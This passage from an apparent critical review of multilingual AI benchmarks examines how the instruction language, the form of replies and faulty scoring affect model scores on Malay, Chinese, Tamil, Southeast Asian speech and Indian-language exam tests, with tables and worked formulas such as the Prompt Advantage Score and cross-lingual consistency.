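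Japanese instructions lower Gemma's score on Japanese questions by 14 points, but matching the instruction language to the question language could still help if they lower scores more on other questions. A 20-point drop on the English set, for example, would mean that matching helped despite the large overall effect of Japanese instructions, while a 5-point drop would mean that it did harm.

Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the instruction language to the question language may amplify cultural stereotypes and so lead the model to the wrong emotion. That would be an interaction, because Japanese instructions would have to lower scores more on Japanese questions than on others. A simpler possibility is that something is wrong with the Japanese instructions, in which case they would lower scores on questions in every language.

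The list of emotions is one possible cause. In CEDAR it is part of the instruction template, so switching to English instructions also translates the answer options. For "amusement", the Japanese list uses *tanoshimi*, which more often means enjoyment or something to look forward to. The Chinese list uses *yuyue*, "joy", which is hard to tell apart from the option for happiness. A model that reads the scene correctly could still pick the wrong word from such a list. Researchers could test this by translating the list and the instructions separately.

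Qwen's results need extra caution. Dai and colleagues used its "Thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and set a maximum length of 128 tokens. If that limit applied to the reply, many replies would end before the model reached an answer, especially in languages that need more tokens for the same content.

### MULTI and P-MMEVAL: a point or two

Changing the instructions to English made hardly any difference in an older image test, *MULTI*. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 18,000 questions from Chinese school, university, driving and civil-service exams. They tried different instructions on a subset of 500 hard questions, many with images. In one condition, they translated the Chinese instructions into English and left the questions in Chinese. Scores are percentages of the available points, because a question with several right answers earns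 partial credit.

| Model | Chinese instructions | English instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 36.3 | 35.6 | −0.7 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.3 | 25.0 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0 | 40.8 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 53.1 | 53.9 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.5 | 20.2 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 36.3 | 37.6 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 33.4 | 34.0 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.9 | 46.1 | −0.8 |

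Zhu and colleagues report an average gain of 1.0 point and call the influence of the prompt language "limited but non-negligible", but the effect could also be zero. With 500 questions, the margin of error for an unpaired comparison is 5 to 6 points, and every model's change is well below that. Six of the eight models improved, but if each model were equally likely to improve or decline, at least six would improve about one time in seven.

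The same experiment includes two other changes for comparison. Deleting the sentence that names the subject and the type of question moved scores by between −1.9 and +2.7 points, about as much as changing the language did. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had much larger effects, from −8.9 for Qwen2-VL-7B to +12.2 for GPT-4o-mini. (Qwen2-VL-7B ignored the request and answered directly on about 40% of the questions.)

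The results for text are similar. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of the 18 open models they tested on P-MMEVAL, their ten-language benchmark, under three sets of instructions:

| Task | Instructions in the question's language | English instructions | English instructions with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMMLU) | 44.30 | 44.69 | 45.70 |
| Logic (MLogiQA) | 42.27 | 41.96 | 44.88 |
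| Mathematics (MGSM) | 62.13 | 64.17 | 63.28 |
| Common sense (MHellaSwag) | 52.03 | 53.37 | 59.07 |
| Inference between sentences (XNLI) | 54.49 | 55.31 | 64.08 |
| Translation (FLORES-200) | 30.00 | 24.31 | 29.18 |

On the first five tasks, changing the instruction language changed the average score by about 2 points at most. Translation was the exception. English instructions did worse there because the models tended to reply in English when the task was to write in another language. A few worked examples in the target language recovered most of the loss, presumably because they showed the models which language to use.

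The worked examples also raised scores by almost 9 points on XNLI and almost 6 on MHellaSwag. Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to replies that were easier to parse automatically. If so, the format of the replies affected these scores much more than the language of the instructions.

But an average over 18 models can hide large effects in opposite directions. The next test has results for each model, and one model departs sharply from the pattern.

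### MyCulture: did models learn Malaysian culture in English?

*MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025) is a text-only benchmark with questions written in Malay about Malaysian food, dress, customs, arts, entertainment and religion. It has 1,326 questions in an ordinary multiple-choice format and the same number in a stricter one. In a strict question, the model might see four statements about Malaysian food and have to list exactly the letters of the true ones. In other questions, it has to put the stages of a Chinese New Year celebration in order or match traditional costumes with states.

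For seven models, Hew and colleagues compared Malay, English and Chinese instructions on the strict questions, which stayed in Malay. In a separate experiment, they made the models reply in a fixed data structure instead of free text. The last column below shows those scores, which are comparable with the Malay column because both experiments have the same free-text baseline.

| Model | Malay instructions | English instructions | Chinese instructions | Fixed reply structure |
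|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.39 | 38.98 | 37.93 | 41.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.86 | 34.31 | 34.69 | 37.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.17 | 40.79 | 39.29 | 2.87 |
| SEA-LION-V3 70B | 37.85 | 39.14 | 39.51 | 43.06 |
| SEA-LION-V3 8B | 22.40 | 8.06 | 20.13 | 26.92 |
| MaLLaM Small 2.5 | 19.45 | 23.53 | 25.56 | 38.31 |
| MaLLaM Tiny 2.5 | 18.70 | 23.60 | 25.64 | 38.15 |

Six of the seven models scored higher with English instructions than with Malay ones, and five scored higher with Chinese than with Malay. Hew and colleagues conclude that models learn about Malaysian culture mainly through English and Chinese.

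The scores don't support that very well. The unpaired margin is 3 to 4 points, and only the two MaLLaM models, which a Malaysian company developed, clearly gain more than that. The two GPT-4o models hardly changed. SEA-LION 8B lost 14 points with English instructions, so the average gain from English over all seven models is only 0.1 points. (For Chinese it is 2.1.)

The questions were also in Malay throughout, so a model that had learned about Malaysian costumes from English websites still had to recognise *Baju Kurung Teluk Belanga* in a Malay question and connect the name with what it had learned. English instructions might make that easier by nudging the model towards English, but the experiment provides no direct evidence of this.

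A simpler explanation is that some models follow Malay instructions less well, especially instructions about how to reply. The best evidence comes from the MaLLaM models, whose scores roughly doubled, from about 19% to 38%, when Hew and colleagues forced them to reply in a fixed structure. The structure can't have taught them anything about Malaysia, so they must have known the answers to many questions that they got wrong in free text. Their scores rose by 4 to 5 points with English instructions and 6 to 7 with Chinese ones. Both gains are much smaller than the 19 points the models were losing through the form of their replies, so better-formed replies could account for them.

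The explanation also fits GPT-4o, which gained less than 3 points from the fixed structure and less than 1 from English. It can also account for SEA-LION 8B, whose score fell from 22% to 8%. If the knowledge were stored in English, English instructions should have helped this model too. The fall looks much more like a breakdown in the format of its replies. DeepSeek-V3 certainly had a breakdown of this kind when it failed to follow the required data structure and dropped to 3%.

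Models still seem likely to have learned some Malaysian culture in English or Chinese, given how little Malay text there is on the web. A better test would compare the instruction languages again using the fixed structure. If English instructions still helped, the form of the reply could not be the reason. Researchers could also translate the questions themselves and check whether models do better in Malay on customs that only Malay sources describe.

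### SEA-SpeechBench: the Prompt Advantage Score

The largest differences come from speech tests. *SEA-SPEECHBENCH* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 97,194 samples in 11 languages with official status in Southeast Asia. The nine tasks include transcribing speech, translating it into English and recognising the speaker's gender or emotion. Every recording had written instructions in both English and the language of the recording.

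To compare languages, they defined a *Prompt Advantage Score* (PAS). The calculation starts with one model $M$, one task $T$ and one language $L$. Let $s_{\text{SEA}}$ be the score with instructions in the local language and $s_{\text{EN}}$ the score with English ones. The relative difference is

$$d_{M,T,L} = \frac{|s_{\text{SEA}} - s_{\text{EN}}|}{\frac{|s_{\text{SEA}}| + |s_{\text{EN}}|}{2} + \varepsilon}$$

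where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Next, take the median of $d$ over all the models, $\tilde d_{T,L}$, and the share of models that did better with local instructions, $w_{T,L}$. The score for the task is

$$\text{PAS}_{T,L} = 2(w_{T,L} - 0.5)\,\tilde d_{T,L}$$

The score for a language is the average over its tasks. It is positive if local instructions tend to win and negative if English ones do. (For error rates, where lower is better, Liao and colleagues first convert each score $s$ to $1/(1+s)$.)

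For gender recognition in Malay, for example, 5 of the 13 models whose scores the paper lists by dataset did better with Malay instructions, so $w = 5/13$ and the first factor is −0.23. The second factor, the median relative difference, is 0.30. Multiplying the two factors gives −0.07, or −7.0 on the scale of the published scores, which appear to be 100 times the formula's result.

| Language | Prompt Advantage Score |
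|---|---|
| Chinese | +0.2 |
| English | 0.0 |
| Indonesian | −0.3 |
| Filipino, Vietnamese, Malay, Lao, Thai | between −1.9 and −9.0 |
| Burmese, Tamil, Khmer | between −19.5 and −41.2 |

English scores zero automatically because its "local" instructions are also in English. The PAS is a relative difference multiplied by a measure of how much the models agree, so it can't be read as points of accuracy. The paper's abstract is therefore wrong to describe the bottom of the range as a gap of up to 41 percentage points. In the Malay example, the PAS is −7.0, while the average loss across the 13 models is 5.2 points.

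A score near zero can mean that half the models gain and half lose, so the choice of instructions can still harm some models' results. In the Malay example, Qwen2-Audio fell from 93.9 to 54.6 with Malay instructions, while the smallest Gemma model rose from 13.6 to 36.6. Even in Indonesian, where the PAS is −0.3, Qwen2-Audio lost 20 points and GPT-4o lost 16 on one of the gender datasets. The PAS is useful for finding languages where most models lose, but someone choosing instructions for a particular model needs that model's own scores.

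For Tamil and Khmer, many of the losses are too large to be explained by errors in recognising the audio alone. On one set of Tamil recordings, Qwen2-Audio scored 98.8 on identifying speakers' gender with English instructions and 13.6 with Tamil ones. The recordings were the same in both runs, so the model could evidently distinguish male from female voices. The score is macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two genders. Random guessing would get about 50, and always giving the same answer would get about 33. A score of 13.6 therefore suggests that most replies matched neither "male" nor "female" in the scoring program's list of English and Tamil labels.

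It may also have understood the question. Liao and colleagues checked this with another model, MERaLiON-2-3B. They gave it the instructions for recognising a speaker's age, without any audio, and asked it to translate them into English and say what kind of answer they required. It got this right every time in Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. With the recordings, it still did better under English instructions in all four languages, by 15.2 points in Tamil and by between 1.6 and 5.6 in the others. This is a small check on one model, but it means that a model may follow instructions less well even when it understands them. The problem may arise only when the model has to apply the instructions to a sound or an image.

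### Why Malay and Indonesian differ

Indonesian has a PAS near zero, while Malay is in the group with moderate penalties, although the two languages are very similar. One reason is that the two averages cover different tasks. The Malay average covers transcription, translation, gender recognition and speaker recognition (deciding whether two clips are of the same person). The Indonesian average includes the first three, but instead of speaker recognition it has spoken questions, emotion recognition and two tasks about finding words at particular times in a recording.

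Malay and Indonesian look more alike on the tasks they share. For translation, both sets of recordings come from FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in many languages. Local instructions raised BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, for 6 of the 13 models in Malay and 7 of 13 in Indonesian. From these results, the formula gives a PAS of −1.0 for Malay and +0.6 for Indonesian, which is hardly a difference. For gender recognition, 5 of 13 models did better with local instructions in each language. The PAS is −7.0 for Malay and, with the two Indonesian datasets averaged, −3.0 for Indonesian. The recordings for this task differ between the two languages, so the 4-point difference might have nothing to do with language.

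Speaker recognition, which only Malay has, gets a PAS of about −6. It is one of four tasks, so it contributes about −1.5 to the Malay average. It may also contain a translation error. In the paper's Malay example, the question uses the correct word for a person speaking, *penutur*, but the answer is *pembesar suara berbeza*, "the loudspeakers are different". The Vietnamese example has the same mistake. If the scoring program checks for this wording, it could mark a model wrong for correctly answering that the *penutur* are different.

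There may still be a real difference between the languages. Indonesian has about ten times as much web text as Malay, and a model could well have seen more instructions in it. The cleanest test would be to give each model the same Malay recordings with instructions in Malay, Indonesian and English. If models scored higher with Indonesian instructions than with Malay ones, the greater amount of Indonesian training text would be a plausible reason.

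### Why the effect ranges from negligible to large

Liao and colleagues published scores for each dataset, so we can compare results one factor at a time. The effect of the model is the easiest to see. On the Tamil recordings where Qwen2-Audio's score fell by 85 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by 12, from 95.4 to 83.6. But a strong model's score can still fall sharply in some languages. On gender recognition, Gemini dropped from 98.9 to 39.0 with Khmer instructions.

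The effect of changing the instruction language can reverse depending on the task. Malay instructions raised the BLEU score of Kimi-Audio, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, from 6.2 to 20.0 for translating Malay speech, but lowered its score on Malay speaker recognition from 45.4 to 24.7.

The output format is probably part of the reason. When the answer should be in the local language, local instructions show the model which language to write in. SeaLLMs-Audio's word error rate on the Malay FLEURS recordings fell from 0.76 to 0.29 when the instructions were in Malay. Likewise, in P-MMEVAL's translation task, English instructions produced English replies. When the answer is a label such as "female", a local instruction is riskier, because the model may answer with a word that the scoring program doesn't recognise. This is less likely when the answer is a single letter, which may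 be why the instruction language mattered so little for most tasks in MULTI and P-MMEVAL.

*Language* still matters when the model, the task and the source of the recordings stay the same. These are Kimi-Audio's scores for gender recognition on Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings:

| Language of the recordings | English instructions | Local instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
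| Vietnamese | 95.9 | 93.8 | −2.1 |
| Indonesian | 94.6 | 91.9 | −2.6 |
| Chinese | 90.5 | 74.8 | −15.8 |
| Thai | 96.9 | 67.7 | −29.2 |
| Tamil | 92.9 | 33.6 | −59.3 |

The order roughly matches the PAS, except for Chinese. Chinese has the best PAS of any language in the benchmark, and Kimi-Audio comes from a Chinese developer, yet the model lost almost 16 points with Chinese instructions. On another set of Chinese recordings, taken from television dialogue, its score rose by 1 point with Chinese instructions.

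## MMA-ASIA: Singapore questions in English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil

MMA-ASIA is a benchmark of questions about eight Asian countries. Its Singapore questions come in English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, so unlike MUCAR it measures the language gap on the same questions. On the image questions, most models scored only a few points lower in Malay than in English. Most dropped further in Chinese, although Chinese has far more web text than Malay. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.6% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. The larger drop in Chinese is probably partly due to models knowing less about Singapore in that language, but the scoring rule may have caused much of GPT-4o's fall.

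### How the questions were made

For *MMA-ASIA*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited teams of native speakers in China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam, all of whom had lived in their team's country for more than ten years. The teams wrote multiple-choice questions about everyday subjects such as food, transport, buildings and history. Over 79% of the questions require a model to combine at least two facts.

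Each country has two sets of 500 questions, one text-only and one with images. The teams also rephrased each image question as text, keeping the options and the correct answer, and then turned the rephrased questions into synthetic speech. A model can therefore get the same question as an image with text, as text alone or as audio with written options.

Seven countries each have a local-language version and an English one, and Singapore has a version in each of its four official languages. Each of these 18 versions has 1,500 written items, for the paper's total of 27,000 without the audio.

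One text-only Singapore item asks which common noodle dishes often include prawns and lime. The options are char kway teow, laksa, fried Hokkien mee and crayfish noodles. According to Zheng and colleagues' notes, char kway teow and fried Hokkien mee both fit. The source version is in Tamil, and the English version spells laksa as "Leksa", apparently because a model transcribed the Tamil word by sound. GPT-4o translated most questions into English, Claude 4 translated the Tamil ones, and people checked the results. The team doesn't describe how it translated questions between Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

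The model is instructed to return "all possible option letters" and then explain its choice in English. It scores a point only if its letters exactly match the correct answer. On the noodle item, a model gets no points for answering only A or for answering A, B and C. The guidelines required at least one correct option per question, but the paper doesn't report how many questions have more than one.

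The instructions changed language along with the question, so the score gaps reflect both changes. The explanations stayed in English because GPT-4o checked them against the team's notes. In a "Chinese" run, the model read Chinese and wrote English. The answer letters were supposed to come first, which would keep the English explanation from influencing the choice, but models didn't always follow that order. In one printed reply, the model described the picture and reasoned in English before it chose an answer.

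### Accuracy on the image questions

Seven models answered the Singapore image questions in all four languages. Their accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Model | English | Malay | Tamil | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6 | 68.4 | 62.4 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 53.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2 | 55.2 | 49.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.8 | 45.6 | 22.6 | 40.8 |
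| GLM-4.1V-9B | 52.8 | 41.8 | 34.8 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.4 | 38.6 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 39.4 | 35.0 | 15.0 | 32.2 |

With 500 questions, the unpaired margin of error on a gap between two languages is about 6 points. Every model scored lower in Chinese than in English by more than this margin, and every model except Gemini did so in Tamil. In Malay, only Qwen2.5-VL (7.2 points lower) and GLM (11.0 points lower) did.

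Six of the seven models scored lower in Chinese than in Malay. The difference exceeds the margin for four of them: GPT-4o (38.2 points), Claude (20.6), Qwen2.5-Omni (8.6) and Gemini (6.8). Qwen2.5-VL's 4.8-point difference is within the margin, although a paired test might well detect a difference of that size. GLM scored 3 points higher in Chinese, which is also within the margin.

The four open models did worst in Tamil, as the amount of training text would suggest. The three closed models did worst in Chinese.

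### Is the loss in reading or in seeing?

A model could understand a Chinese question but fail to connect the picture with the right Chinese word. If that were the main problem, the losses should shrink when the rephrased version replaces the picture with text. This table gives each model's loss relative to English, in points, with the picture and without it:

| Model | Malay: image | Malay: text | Tamil: image | Tamil: text | Chinese: image | Chinese: text |
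|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 14.6 | 40.4 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 22.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 7.2 | 6.8 | 30.2 | 32.2 | 12.0 | 21.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 11.0 | 10.6 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 4.8 | 14.2 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 13.4 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.4 | 5.0 | 24.4 | 25.2 | 7.2 | 19.8 |

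In 14 of the 21 comparisons, the loss was larger without the picture. Where it was smaller, the difference was at most 3.4 points. The loss therefore comes mostly from how the models read the text or reply to it.

Pictures can make up for a model's weak reading of a language. In Tamil, GPT-4o scored 53.6% on the text version and 62.4% with the picture, and Gemini rose from 52.4% to 60.8%. Their English scores hardly changed. The picture is the same in every language, so a model that has it probably needs to understand less of the Tamil.

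Gemini did better in Malay than in Chinese on both written versions, but on spoken questions it scored 47.0% in Chinese and 41.4% in Malay. The 5.6-point difference is just within the margin. Zheng and colleagues used an in-house speech synthesiser for Malay and a public one for Chinese, so the Malay audio may have been harder to follow. When they also converted the answer options to speech, Gemini fell to 28.8% in Chinese and 16.0% in Malay.

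### Why Chinese scores fell below Malay

If the models were simply bad at Chinese, they should also do badly in Chinese on other subjects. Most did not. Here is each model's Chinese score minus its English score on the image questions about the two countries:

| Model | Questions about China | Questions about Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −5.6 | −40.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +6.8 | −9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +14.0 | −22.6 |
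| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +9.4 | −12.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | +20.2 | −8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +7.0 | −13.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | +6.4 | −7.2 |

Six of the seven models scored higher in Chinese than in English on the questions about China. Claude, for example, scored 47.6% in Chinese and 33.6% in English. All seven scored lower in Chinese than in English on the questions about Singapore, so a general weakness in Chinese can't explain the pattern.

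Local names may be part of the reason. Bukit Timah, a district of Singapore, is spelled the same in English and Malay, but Chinese transliterates it as 武吉知马. Singaporean Chinese also has its own everyday words, such as 巴刹 (*bāshā*, from the Malay *pasar*) for a market. Singapore's government and schools work mainly in English, so models probably learned most of their facts about the country from English text. Malay names would be easier to connect with those facts than Chinese ones.

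Names alone don't explain the lower Chinese scores. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all did better in Tamil than in Chinese on the image questions, even though Bukit Timah also has to be written in a different script in Tamil, and Tamil has much less training text than Chinese.

Translation faults in the Chinese version, such as the wrong word for a dish or two mixed-up options, could also have lowered every model's score. Gemini lost 9.2 of its 62.2 points in Chinese. If faulty items were the only cause and no model could get them right, they would make up about 15% of the set, which is a rough upper limit. Faults on that scale would lower GPT-4o's score by about 10 points and Claude's by about 8. Their scores fell by 40 and 23 points, so most of their losses must have come from something else.

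GPT-4o seems to have had an additional problem with Chinese that was not specific to Singapore. Its Chinese score relative to English was 20 points worse than Claude's on the China images and 18 points worse on the Singapore images. On the text-only and rephrased questions, it was 10 to 19 points worse for both countries. Weaker Chinese alone probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o scored 62.4% in Tamil on the same Singapore questions, and it is hard to believe that it understands Tamil twice as well as Chinese.

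The scoring rule is a more plausible explanation. "All possible option letters" can mean every correct answer or every answer that might be correct. Zheng and colleagues print only the English instructions. If the Chinese translation leans towards the second meaning, a model could add extra letters and lose points on questions it understood. This would explain GPT-4o's whole loss only if the model added a letter on more than half of the questions it could otherwise answer.

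In one example printed in the paper, the model was asked which of four men Guan Yu, a famous Chinese general, killed. The correct answer is Yan Liang. The model wrote that Guan Yu had also killed Wen Chou, another option, but that the question wanted a single answer. It chose only Yan Liang and got the point. It would have got nothing if it had listed every option it thought was right.

Qwen2.5-Omni's results also suggest that the format of its replies affected its scores. On the Singapore questions in Chinese, without pictures, it scored 21.4% when the questions were written and 39.4% when they were spoken, with the options in written Chinese both times. The difference was larger for the questions about Mongolia in Mongolian, where it scored 2.6% on the written version and 43.8% on the spoken one. Picking one letter at random would score about 25% if every question had a single correct answer,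 so 2.6% looks like a failure to reply in the expected way rather than a lack of knowledge about Mongolia.

Zheng and colleagues had a language model extract the answer letters from each reply, so it should handle a Malay reply such as "Jawapan: C". The model returned "NA" when it found no choice. Publishing the number of NAs and the average number of letters extracted per reply in each language would show how much of the drop in the Chinese score came from the scoring. To test the effect of names, researchers could add the English name in brackets after each Chinese one and rerun the questions.

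### When the local language beats English

Zheng and colleagues argue that a local language can give better results than English when a model works well in that language, because local texts contain names and terms that rarely appear in English texts. Their example is *Wuhu*, a lineage among the ancestors of the Uyghurs. It has no standard English name, and a model may not recognise the transliteration. Names would then favour Chinese for questions about China, but English for questions about Singapore.

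The results from the other countries support this only in part. The table below gives the local-language score minus the English score, averaged over GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini:

| Country and language | Image questions | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | +19.4 | −1.5 |
| Vietnam (Vietnamese) | +9.7 | +1.9 |
| China (Chinese) | +5.1 | −1.9 |
| Indonesia (Indonesian) | +1.9 | +0.5 |
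| South Korea (Korean) | 0.0 | +5.0 |
| Japan (Japanese) | −3.5 | −2.0 |
| Mongolia (Mongolian) | −11.2 | −12.5 |

Zheng and colleagues cite Japanese as an example of the local advantage, but these three models did slightly worse in Japanese than in English on both sets. The large advantages, in Hindi and Vietnamese, appear only on the image questions. If the models knew more about India in Hindi, Hindi should also have helped on the text-only questions, which cover Indian culture too. A 19-point difference on the image questions and none on the text-only questions suggests that something may have gone wrong when the Indian image questions were translated into English.

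The same caution applies to Claude's 14-point advantage in Chinese on the China images. The advantage was 4.8 points on the rephrased versions of those questions, which is within the margin, and 0.2 points on the text-only set. Gemini's results support the local-knowledge argument better, because its Chinese score was 7 to 8 points above its English score on all three versions.

Local knowledge also can't help a model that barely understands the language. All three models' scores fell sharply on questions about Mongolia when asked in Mongolian. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 African languages. Native speakers in 12 countries wrote its questions about their own cultures, yet models got almost none of the open-ended image questions right when asked in those languages. Its separate tests of language skill, which don't depend on cultural knowledge, also showed large gaps between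 the African languages and English.

Repeating the China–Singapore comparison with different questions would help separate local knowledge from translation faults. CVQA, another benchmark of cultural image questions, would allow this because it includes Chinese questions for both countries (*Cultural awareness in AI*, an article from the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI). But it has as few as 200 questions per country and language, so the margin of error would be about 10 points.

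### The same answer in four languages

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model gives the same answers in different languages. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues calculate cross-lingual consistency:

$$C_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\frac{g_q}{\binom{m_q}{s}}$$

$N$ is the number of questions, and $m_q$ is the number of languages in which question $q$ exists. The denominator is the number of possible groups of $s$ languages, and $g_q$ is the number of those groups in which the model gives the same answer in every language. With four languages, there are six groups of two and one group of four.

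Here is an invented example with three questions:

| Question | Correct | English | Malay | Tamil | Chinese | Matching pairs | All four match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | 3 of 6 | No |
| 2 | D | C | C | C | C | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | B | A | B | A | B | 2 of 6 | No |

For pairs of languages,

$$C_2 = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{3}{6}+\frac{6}{6}+\frac{2}{6}\right) \approx 0.61$$

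For all four languages together, it is 1/3, or 0.33, because the answers fully agree on only one question, which the model got wrong in every language. The model got one question out of three right in English and a different one right in Chinese, so its accuracy is the same in both languages.

On the Singapore image questions too, Gemini's scores in two languages can be close even when its answers often differ. Its English and Tamil scores are only 1.4 points apart, a net difference of seven questions out of 500, but its answers matched on just 60.6% of the questions and differed on the other 197. Its English and Malay answers matched more often, on 64.2% of the questions, even though those scores are slightly further apart. Given the English and Malay accuracy figures, between 22 and 105 of these 321 matching answers were wrong.

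These figures also put an upper bound on the paired standard error, which normally requires item-by-item results to calculate. Gemini's English and Malay answers differed on 179 questions, and it could be right in only one of the two languages on those questions alone. The paired standard error of the gap between its English and Malay scores is therefore at most 2.7 points, compared with 3.1 points for the unpaired standard error.

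Some answers would match by chance. Two random choices among four letters match 25% of the time, and two fairly accurate sets of answers match more often because both tend to contain the correct option. If Gemini's errors in English and Malay were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, about 42% of its answers would match, given its accuracy in each language. The actual figure was 64.2%, so Gemini tended to get the same questions right, or make the same mistakes, in both languages.

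Across all four languages, no model exceeded 45% consistency, and Gemini came closest. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that strong agreement between pairs of languages does not guarantee agreement across all of them. But the figure has to fall as languages are added, because a single different answer is enough to break the match. Four random choices would all match only 1.6% of the time. Gemini's English and Chinese answers matched on 55.2% of the questions, so its four-way figure couldn't have been higher than that. If matching English in one language had no bearing on matching it in another, the four-way figure would be

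$$0.642 \times 0.606 \times 0.552 \approx 0.21$$

A result close to 45% is therefore nearer to the highest possible value than to the 21% expected if matches were independent. Many of Gemini's disagreements between languages must have fallen on the same questions, while it gave the same answer in every language on many others.

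## Exam questions translated in full: Indian languages, Korean and Chinese

The answer to a question about a circuit diagram or a triangle doesn't depend on local names or customs, so translated exam questions avoid some of the problems with the Singapore questions. On such tests, the models covered here mostly lost no more than 2 or 3 points in Chinese, but an average of 10 to 25 points across six Indian languages. Unreadable replies, scoring faults and translation errors explain part of the Indian-language losses, and possibly all of them for one model.

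### Six Indian languages

*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026) tested eight models on the same 980 questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The questions come from three English benchmarks: 400 from MathVista (mathematics with charts, diagrams and photographs), 400 from ScienceQA (school science) and 180 from MMMU (college-level exams). IndicTrans2, an open translation system for Indian languages, translated the questions and answer options, and nobody edited the translations. The instructions were also in the language being tested, while the images stayed the same.

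The table gives each model's English accuracy in per cent and the points it lost in each Indian language. The last column leaves out the MathVista questions.

| Model | English accuracy | Hindi loss | Bengali loss | Marathi loss | Tamil loss | Telugu loss | Kannada loss | Average loss | Average loss without MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
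| Gemma 3-27B | 51.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 55.4 | 12.0 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.9 | 20.8 | 21.6 | 28.8 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.3 | 16.2 | 11.2 | 14.7 | 16.1 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 15.5 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.3 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
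| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.6 | 15.8 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 20.4 | 28.9 |
| Aya-Vision-8B | 42.0 | 8.4 | 20.3 | 16.9 | 27.1 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 21.9 | 30.5 |

Every model did worse in every Indian language than in English, and all 48 differences were statistically significant in a paired test. Qwen3-VL-30B ranked first in English but fourth on the Indian-language average.

The MathVista results need separate treatment because Swastik R reports a scoring fault. For 114 of these questions, the answer key contains the text of the right option instead of its letter. Translation changed that text, sometimes only from "6cm" to "6 cm", so the scoring program could no longer match it. For the five models run through online services, the program could give credit for all 114 questions in English but only 24 or 25 in each Indian language, which could add up to 9.2 points to a model's loss. For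 the three models run locally (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL and Aya), the program gave no credit for these questions in any language, which lowers their scores but doesn't favour English.

Excluding the part of the test with the faulty answer key changes Gemma's result the most. On the 580 questions from ScienceQA and MMMU, Gemma did as well in the Indian languages as in English, so its 9.8-point loss comes entirely from the excluded part. The other seven models still lost between 7 and 31 points on those 580 questions.

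### How unreadable replies create a gap

Answer extraction was a larger problem for some models. The program searched for a standalone Latin letter from A to D, or for a number if the question had no options. It didn't recognise option letters in Indian scripts, the words for "yes" and "no", or the text of an option. A model that replied in Telugu with the full text of the correct option got no credit.

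Let $v$ be the share of replies that the program can read and $r$ the accuracy among those replies. If unreadable replies count as wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = v \times r$$

Suppose a model gets half of its readable replies right in both English and Telugu, so $r = 0.5$ in each. If the program can read 95% of the English replies and 65% of the Telugu ones, the scores are 47.5% and 32.5%. The scores differ by 15 points even though $r$ is the same in both languages.

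Aya-Vision's real results in Telugu combine this effect with a genuine weakness:

| | English | Telugu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable replies (%) | 9.1 | 58.9 | |
| Accuracy, unreadable replies counted as wrong | 42.0 | 11.6 | 30.4 |
| Accuracy among readable replies | 46.2 | 28.2 | 18.0 |
| Accuracy, unreadable replies credited at the rate of guessing | 44.6 | 28.3 | 16.3 |

Between 12 and 14 points of the 30-point gap depend on how the unreadable replies are scored. The rest looks like a real loss, since 28% is about the score Swastik R calculates for guessing. Both corrections are approximate, because the questions with unreadable replies may be harder or easier than the others.

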